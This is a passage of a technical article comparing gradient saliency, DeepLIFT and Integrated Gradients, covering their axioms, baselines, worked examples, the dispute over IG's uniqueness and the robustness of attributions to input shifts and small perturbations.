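# The robustness of Integrated Gradients compared with DeepLIFT and saliency maps, and the manipulation of attributions

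## How gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients score an input

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model, usually a neural network, by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. The features are pixels in an image, words or pieces of words in a sentence, and the applicant's recorded attributes in a loan application. Practitioners usually display an image's scores as a heatmap over the picture, often with red for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. Gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients (IG) are three widely used attribution methods.

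*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG and applied it to several networks. One grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and a specialist can check whether the high scores fall on lesions. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the scores exposed an unwanted shortcut in which the word "charles" pushed the network towards the label for yes/no questions. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture.

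*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes two of the riskier uses. A doctor may choose a biopsy site based on which part of a pathology image led to a verdict of malignancy, and a lender or borrower may want to know why a model rated someone a credit risk. Readers in such settings often mistake a high score for a cause. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns against this because most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

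### The number that an attribution explains

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the class score or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

An attribution can explain either the class score or the class probability, and the choice changes the result. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought gradient saliency to deep image classifiers, used the class score. The reason came from a related task, generating an image that maximises a class, where the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

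Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where they give an arithmetical reason for scoring the logit rather than the sigmoid's output. For example, suppose a logit y = x₁ + x₂ passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and contributions are measured from x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the output is 0.5. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x₁ receives the whole rise of 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, but each input receives 0.25, so the score of x₁ halves even though its value has doubled. Scored on the logit, x₁ would receive 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

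Ghorbani and colleagues also compute attributions for the logit in their attack experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for an output between 0 and 1, but the formula also works for a logit.

### Gradient saliency

For a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, the weights already tell how strongly each feature moves the score. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Close to any one input, though, its score behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives at that input, and Simonyan and colleagues took the size of these derivatives as the attribution:

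$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the saliency map keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

A saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the sign, so the map cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left saliency maps out of their comparison for that reason. Keeping the sign can also be a problem in photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background can produce gradients of opposite sign for the same object.

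Two variants of the gradient recur in the literature. Gradient times input multiplies each signed derivative by the feature's own value, xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

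The motivation for SmoothGrad concerns stability, meaning how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Smilkov and colleagues tracked a single pixel's derivatives along a segment in image space so short that the images at its two ends look the same to a person. The network classified every image on the segment correctly, yet the derivatives changed significantly. They suggested that much of the visual noise in saliency maps comes from these local fluctuations.

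Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the scores measure. Ancona and colleagues use a linear forecast of someone's capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts invested, so it ranks the second investment higher. If the investor has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, and the first ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, which describes how the output would respond to a tiny further change in the input. They call the product a global attribution, which describes what each feature has contributed compared with its absence. IG and DeepLIFT are both global methods.

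### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

"Absence" needs a definition, and the baseline supplies it. The baseline x′ is a reference input, such as a black image, against which the method measures contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues take the straight line from x′ to the input x, average the gradient over all points on it, and multiply by the difference between the two ends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

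Here F is the output under explanation and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For an image with a black baseline, the path is the same picture fading in from darkness. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

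Each point needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which is highly nonlinear.

Any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline receives a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the attributions will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognises it correctly. Gradient times input has the same limitation, since it amounts to using a baseline of zeros.

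Changing the baseline can also redistribute the scores, even when the network and input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct for their baselines, so an attribution reported without its baseline is incomplete.

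Choosing a baseline is partly a matter of judgement. Sundararajan and colleagues want one that gives an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have an "elephant" score of zero, but using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attribution. For text, their baseline replaces the word representations with a vector of zeros. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

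### DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, but no path. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records every neuron's activation in both passes. It then explains the difference between each neuron's two activations by passing this difference backwards from the output, layer by layer, to the input features.

The bookkeeping runs on what Shrikumar and colleagues call multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it, so it plays the part of a derivative for a finite step. Across a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. Across a nonlinearity y = f(z), the Rescale rule sets it to the ratio of the two differences:

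$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}$$

where z and z′ are the values that enter the nonlinearity for the input and the baseline. When they nearly coincide, the ordinary derivative takes the ratio's place, to avoid dividing by almost nothing. Multipliers then combine as derivatives do, by multiplying along each route through the network and adding over routes. The score of feature i is its total multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues also offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately; the attack experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues use Rescale.

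DeepLIFT is therefore closely related to IG. The ratio Δy/Δz is the average slope of the nonlinearity between z′ and z, which is what IG would compute for that one unit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats DeepLIFT Rescale as IG applied one layer at a time. The two can still differ for a whole network, because DeepLIFT multiplies averages taken separately at each unit, whereas IG averages the complete product along one path. DeepLIFT is faster because it needs only one backward pass, while IG needs one for every point sampled on the path.

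### A saturated function

A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues separates gradient saliency from the other two. It uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common nonlinearity in image networks, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The function is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

with baseline 0 and input 2. It climbs with slope 1 from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1 and stays flat from there on, so f(2) = 1. Researchers say that such a function saturates: past x = 1, more of the feature makes no further difference.

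Moving from the baseline to the input raises the output by 1, and only x can account for the change. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so gradient saliency gives x a score of 0, as does gradient times input (2 × 0 = 0). SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is large enough to move some copies of the input below x = 1.

For IG, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. The finite sum with 20 points approximates this as 2 × 9/20 = 0.9, because 9 of the gradients equal 1 under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at its corner. With 100 points, it gives 0.98.

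For DeepLIFT, the value entering the ReLU, z = 1 − x, goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, a difference of −2. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The Rescale multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The steps before and after the ReLU each reverse the sign, so the total multiplier is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2, and the score is again 2 × 1/2 = 1.

The agreement is no accident. IG satisfies a property called completeness: the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

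$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to the path, where adding up the slopes gives the total change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to have the same property, which they call summation-to-delta. The example has only one feature, so completeness requires its score to be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers also use completeness to check the finite sum. In the example, 20 points leave a gap of 10%, which is a reason to use more.

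When an input has several features, completeness fixes the sum of their scores but not how that sum is divided, so IG and DeepLIFT can score the features differently. DeepLIFT may even violate completeness when a network multiplies two signals, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example of the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With a baseline of zeros and the input (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. IG gives the features 3/4 and 1/4. DeepLIFT, with the ordinary derivative at the multiplication, gives 1 and 1, which sum to twice the actual rise. On simpler feed-forward networks, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates IG well in most cases.

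### ReLU, softplus and the second derivative

The saturated function consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. Similarly, a network of linear layers and ReLUs divides its many-dimensional input space into regions, with a gradient that is constant inside each region and jumps at the borders. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the jump with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). As x passes 10, the gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to just over 10. With a baseline of 0, the DeepLIFT score rises continuously from 0, and by completeness the IG score does too.

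ReLU has slope 0 for negative values and slope 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is 0 everywhere except at z = 0, where it has no ordinary value. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the second derivative at that point as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1.

An attribution attack is a small input perturbation that changes the attribution while leaving the prediction unchanged. To find one, the attacker computes how the attribution responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels over many small steps. Gradient saliency is already a first derivative of the class score, so its response to a change in the input is a second derivative. The second derivatives for all pairs of features form a matrix called the Hessian, which describes the network's input curvature, or how fast the gradient changes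 as the input moves. For IG, the Hessian enters as a weighted average along the path. In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show the attacker which way to move the pixels, even though the attribution jumps when the input crosses into another region.

Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while they search for the perturbation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do the same, with a parameter β that controls the sharpness of the bend:

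$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus is close to 0 for large negative z and close to z for large positive z, like ReLU, but it has a smooth curve where ReLU has a corner. With β = 1, its derivative is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), which is the sigmoid σ(z). *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) derives this step by step with the chain rule. For general β, the first derivative is σ(βz) and the second is βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)). The second derivative is positive everywhere and peaks at β/4 when z = 0, so the attacker always has a nonzero gradient to follow.

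The choice of β is a compromise between copying the ReLU accurately and having a second derivative large enough for the search. For the saturated function at x = 2, replacing the ReLU with the smooth version at β = 1 gives a gradient of about 0.27 instead of 0, which is inaccurate, but the second derivative has a size of about 0.2, which is plenty for a search. With β = 10, the gradient falls to about 0.00005, very near the true value, but the second derivative shrinks to about 0.0005 because nearly all the curvature is in a narrow band around x = 1. A perturbation that works on the smooth copy might fail on the real network, so both groups ran their altered images through the original ReLU network afterwards.

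Researchers often describe Integrated Gradients as more robust than DeepLIFT and gradient saliency. The claim is based partly on the axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies and partly on experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, who found it the hardest of the three to attack.

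## Robustness to saturation, to rewriting the network and to shifting the input

The first arguments that Integrated Gradients (IG) is robust relied on axioms that don't involve an attacker. They concern networks whose response has levelled off and networks rewritten without changing their output, and IG handles both well. A later test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to compensate. This can change IG's scores but leaves plain gradients exactly the same.

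### Saturation and the Sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues built IG around two properties that they think every attribution method should have. One of them, Sensitivity, requires that if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, the method gives that feature a nonzero score. Gradient saliency violates this when the function changes between the baseline and the input but is flat at the input, as with the saturated function in the previous section.

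DeepLIFT and IG satisfy Sensitivity for the same reason. Both give a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so when only one feature differs, completeness assigns it the whole change in the output. Completeness by itself doesn't quite imply Sensitivity, although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it does. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal* that a method could satisfy completeness and still credit the change in output to features that did not change. For DeepLIFT, the argument also requires a network on which completeness holds, which excludes some networks that multiply two signals.

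Shrikumar and colleagues describe a saturated network with two features, which amounts to

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input (1, 1), both partial derivatives are 0. Occlusion, which resets one feature to its baseline value and measures the drop in the output, also gives each feature a score of 0, because either feature alone saturates the function, so f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both still 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG and DeepLIFT both assign 1/2 to each feature.

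How often saturation matters depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and used each method to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase so that one digit would turn into another. IG did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. The methods differed more in their DNA experiment, where the network had to detect short patterns to which certain proteins bind. The gradient-times-input scores jumped when a match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished stronger matches from weaker ones, whereas the IG and DeepLIFT scores rose gradually.

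Sensitivity does not specify how a method should divide credit when several features differ from the baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives the whole change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, and so does DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues call such a result misleading, since both inputs matter to a minimum, and their RevealCancel rule gives each feature 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik method also gives each feature 1/2. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and consider the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

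One can object that the Sensitivity axiom is the wrong test for gradient saliency. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, the gradient is a local attribution, which should be 0 where the network's output is flat, while Sensitivity is a requirement on global attributions. That seems a fair defence of the gradient as a quantity, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the heatmap to show what each pixel contributed.

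### Two networks that compute the same function

The other axiom is implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if their layers work differently. Gradient saliency satisfies this axiom because a derivative depends only on the function, and IG does too because it is an average of derivatives.

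DeepLIFT does not have it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the inner ReLU or before it. When x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. When x₁ is below 1, the value entering the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0, and the networks are therefore equivalent. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

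For IG, a point on the path is (3α, α), and the value entering the outer ReLU of f is 2α − 1. The output stays at 0 for the first half of the path, and over the second half the gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient over the whole path is therefore (1/2, −1/2), and multiplying by the input differences of 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The calculation for g must give the same scores because g computes the same function.

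On f, DeepLIFT gives the outer ReLU a multiplier of 1/2, because its input goes from −1 to 1 and its output goes from 0 to 1. The inner ReLUs have multipliers of 1, so the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5, the same as IG's. On g, the inner ReLU for x₁ has a multiplier of 2/3, because its input goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores on g are therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

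| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (signed) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT's scores sum to 1 on both networks, so completeness holds and does nothing to prevent the discrepancy.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not for finite differences. This needs qualifying, because finite slopes do multiply correctly in a chain where each unit has a single input: (Δf/Δh) × (Δh/Δx) equals Δf/Δx whenever no denominator is zero. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs. A partial derivative with respect to x₁ holds x₂ fixed, but DeepLIFT changes both features at once, and its Rescale rule applies a single ratio to all the inputs of each nonlinearity. In f, the flat stretch is in the outer ReLU,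 so the ratio of 1/2 shrinks the contributions of both features, whereas in g it is in the inner ReLU, so only x₁'s contribution shrinks.

Shrikumar and colleagues have their own chain rule, for multipliers, and prove that it is consistent with summation-to-delta. This guarantees the total attribution, but how the total is divided between the features still depends on where the nonlinearities are in the network.

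A network with more parameters than it needs can often represent the same function with different sets of parameter values, and the random starting point of training may determine which set the network ends up with. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on the starting point.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on implementation invariance, though. Two training runs usually produce networks that compute slightly different functions, and the axiom only covers networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT's violation may also be small in practice, because where it approximates IG well, as Ancona and colleagues found on simpler networks, its scores on two equivalent networks can't be far apart. And an engineer who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output may find it useful that the scores differ between f and g, because the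 two networks handle the threshold differently.

IG is also not the only method that satisfies implementation invariance. Gradient saliency does too, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a widely used family of attributions derived from game theory, among the methods that do. But of the three methods compared here, only IG satisfies both Sensitivity and implementation invariance, which is the solid part of the axiomatic case for it.

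### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed more than that. They placed IG in a larger family of path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route γ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

IG is the path method that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that path methods are the only methods that satisfy Dummy, Linearity, completeness and implementation invariance together. Under Dummy, a feature that the function ignores scores zero. Under Linearity, the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their attributions. The paper also claims that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, which means that two features that the function treats interchangeably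 get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. It acknowledges that averages over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, satisfy the axioms too. But Shapley–Shubik averages over every order in which the features can be switched from baseline to input, and an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000 factorial orders, which is too many to enumerate.

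Neither claim holds as stated. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, examined the claim about symmetry. They illustrate the role of the path with F = x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score for x₁ is the area under the path, and the score for x₂ is the area above it. Along the curve (t, t²), x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3, although the function is symmetric in the two inputs. A straight line gives each input 1/2.

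However, the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in others, and like IG, it preserves symmetry. They call their rule artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line.

Lerma and Lucas also corrected the proof of completeness. The original proof assumed only that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is not enough. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets that condition, but a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the diagonal, where the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined. They proved completeness for functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in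 the input. Common networks are Lipschitz continuous, and a path rarely runs along points where the function isn't differentiable.

The other claim, about path methods in general, rested on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, an extra demand never lowers the total cost, and no user's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature grows, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing this also admits path methods whose path doubles back.

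For example, suppose F = x₁x₂ again, and the path goes once round the edge of the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then x₁ gets a score of −1 and x₂ gets 2. These scores satisfy completeness, and the method also satisfies Dummy, Linearity and implementation invariance. But a negative score for x₁ makes little sense, because raising x₁ never lowers the product within the square.

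Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such methods with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. They proved that every method satisfying this axiom as well as completeness, Linearity and Dummy is an average over paths that don't double back. They found the same flaw in two other uniqueness arguments, both from 2020.

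Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then found several sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. One set includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. They concede that this looks more natural for dividing the return on a joint investment than for explaining a network. Another set is based on how a method treats simple products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total because x₁ enters the product 100 times, while the Shapley value divides the total equally. They find IG's division fairer, but they think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and expect other properties to favour other methods in other contexts.

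Researchers have continued to design alternative paths. *IG2* (2024) builds its path step by step from gradients and claims completeness, Dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but it loosens some of the definitions. The method uses the network's internal representation of the input, so its invariance covers only the implementation of the layers before that representation.

The axioms support preferring IG to DeepLIFT for anyone who accepts implementation invariance. They don't make IG the only correct method, because each theorem that singles it out relies on at least one assumption that a reasonable person could reject.

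### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further requirement, input invariance. If a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model, it should make no difference to the attribution either. Their test adds a constant vector m to every input and cancels it in the first layer. A first-layer unit computes wᵀx + b from its weights w and its bias b. Replacing b with b − wᵀm gives

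$$w^{T}(x + m) + b - w^{T}m = w^{T}x + b$$

so everything after that point, including the prediction, stays the same. The weights don't change, and neither does the gradient with respect to the input.

If the data are shifted and the network is adjusted to compensate, the gradient stays the same but the IG score can change. Let f(x) = 2x be a network with one feature, with the input x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The gradient is 2, and the IG score is (1 − 0) × 2 = 2. Adding 3 to the data makes the input 4, and the compensated network, f̃(x) = 2x − 6, still outputs 2. The gradient is still 2, but if the baseline stays at 0, the IG score becomes (4 − 0) × 2 = 8.

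Completeness holds in both cases. The shift changes the output at the baseline from 0 to −6, so the attributions must now sum to 2 − (−6) = 8. DeepLIFT also gives 2 and 8, because a single linear step has the same multiplier everywhere, and gradient times input gives the same values. If the baseline moves with the data, from 0 to 3, IG and DeepLIFT both give (4 − 3) × 2 = 2 again.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST with a network of three 1,024-unit ReLU layers and 98.3% accuracy. One version received pixels between 0 and 1, and the other between −1 and 0. Gradient saliency gave identical maps for the two versions. Gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. IG with a black baseline gave identical maps, because the experimenters defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which shifted with the data. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever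 method it was averaging.

IG can be defended here because the shift changes what the baseline depicts. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, and in the shifted version a pixel value of 0 is white, so a baseline of zeros is now a fully white image instead of an empty black one. The white strokes equal this baseline and receive zero attribution, so the attribution goes to the background. The remedy is to choose the baseline for what it depicts, whatever its pixel values.

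Kindermans and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that the right baseline may not be obvious. They added a checkered pattern in place of a uniform constant, and the pattern then appeared in the maps of every IG variant they tested, including the one with the black baseline. Next they designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat. For one chosen digit x and a desired attribution ŝ, the shift is

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

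with the division done pixel by pixel, so that gradient times input at x + m comes out as exactly ŝ. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input and IG, with either baseline, then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

The black baseline fails here because adding the pattern m to all the data turns an empty image into m, so a black image no longer represents an empty one. If the experimenters had also added m to the baseline, IG's scores would not have changed, because the difference between input and baseline would stay the same and the compensated network has the same gradients at every shifted point of the path as the original network has at the corresponding unshifted point.

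Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this as an axiom, affine scale invariance, and justify it by a change of units. A model that takes temperatures in Celsius should get the same attributions as its equivalent in Fahrenheit, provided that the user converts the baseline too. IG satisfies this axiom but fails the test of Kindermans and colleagues. The two differ only in whether the baseline is transformed along with the data.

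The experiment is therefore evidence about baselines more than about averaging gradients. The risk is still real, because a user who receives a trained model may not know how its data was prepared. A cat in a heatmap is obvious, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that anyone would catch the equivalent in an audio or language model. They add that normalising the data before computing attributions would undo this kind of shift, but not every possible transformation.

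The input-shift test also differs from an attribution attack, which leaves the network fixed and slightly changes one input. The test changes the network's biases and shifts the whole dataset. Gradient saliency passes it without error, but this doesn't show that gradient saliency is stable under small perturbations.

### How much the baseline and other settings matter

The equivalent networks f and g illustrate how much the choice of baseline can change the scores. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is still 0, so the total to explain is still 1. But the gradient is now (1, −1) along the whole straight path to the input (3, 1), and IG's scores become (2, −1) instead of (1.5, −0.5). Rewriting the network changed DeepLIFT's scores by the same amount. With the new baseline, DeepLIFT also gives (2, −1) on both networks, so the violation of implementation invariance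 disappears.

DeepLIFT users must also choose a reference. Shrikumar and colleagues call it critical for insightful results, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as the method's only crucial setting besides the rule for nonlinearities.

Many researchers avoid relying on one baseline by averaging over several. Lundstrom and colleagues list versions of IG that average over a black and a white image, or over images from the training data, and others have tried blurred images and random noise. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines. With both a black and a white baseline, a black bird no longer scores zero merely because it is black. Completeness still holds, but the scores now sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. The user still has to choose the distribution of baselines. Sarpong and Commey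 include the baseline in a ten-item checklist of what a study should report.

Other settings can matter too. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much heatmaps change when only one setting of the method changes. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and two standard image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They also tested a version of each classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input.

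In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages, comparing maps from 100 to 800 copies with the map from the usual 50. The maps were almost identical for the specially trained classifiers and consistently less alike for the ordinary ones. On the photograph with the largest gap between the two versions of ResNet-50, the structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.92 for the specially trained version and 0.36 for the ordinary one. With LIME, which explains a prediction by masking random parts of the image, changing the random seed was enough to produce a different map. Bansal and colleagues add that this variation in individual explanations doesn't show up in accuracy scores averaged over a whole dataset, which most studies report.

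As the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad or the number of points on IG's path grows, the result approaches a definite value. Differences between results at small and large numbers are therefore approximation error, which more computation reduces. The other two settings, IG's baseline and the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, are part of the definition of what each method measures, so more computation cannot determine which value is right.

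Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing one classifier's maps can make them more like another's. As they increased the number of copies, SmoothGrad's map for the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the plain gradient map of the specially trained one, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average, even though the two classifiers have different gradients. The researchers report reaching the same conclusion when they compared IG with gradient times input. A method can therefore look steadier partly because it has lost some of the detail that distinguishes one model from another.

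### Why the axioms leave stability open

Stability concerns how much one network's attributions change between two nearby inputs. Implementation invariance, the constant-shift test and Sensitivity do not limit this change. Implementation invariance compares two networks at the same input, the constant-shift test changes the network and the data together so that the changes cancel, and Sensitivity only rules out a score of zero in a special case. Gradient saliency, for example, is implementation invariant and passes the constant-shift test, but in a ReLU network its map jumps whenever the input crosses from one linear region into the next.

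Completeness does not prevent attribution attacks, because it fixes only the sum of the scores. An attack that barely changes the output also barely changes this sum, but it can still move the scores from one feature to another. For example, IG's scores for min(x₁, x₂) shift between the inputs when two nearly equal inputs swap order.

Lundstrom and colleagues proved a more general result. On networks with ReLU or max functions, IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, so there may be no fixed multiple of the input change that limits the change in the scores. Suppose instead that the network is smooth, that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and that the derivative with respect to feature i never exceeds M in size. If the feature ranges from a to b, its IG score is then Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most

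$$M + \frac{|b - a|}{2}\,L$$

The first term comes from multiplying by the difference between input and baseline, and the second from the change in the gradients along the path. M and L are properties of the trained network, and none of the axioms limits either.

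## The experiment in which Integrated Gradients was hardest to attack

The axioms do not limit how much an attribution can change when the input changes slightly, so this has to be measured on real networks. Ghorbani and colleagues measured it in "Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile" by attacking Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and gradient saliency. They presented a short version at a workshop in 2017 and published the full paper in July 2019 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

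Researchers already knew that small changes to an image, known as adversarial examples, could make a network misclassify it. Ghorbani and colleagues attack the explanation instead. They call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce a second image that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, but a substantially different attribution. They warn that such attacks may be especially hard to detect, because checking the label doesn't reveal them.

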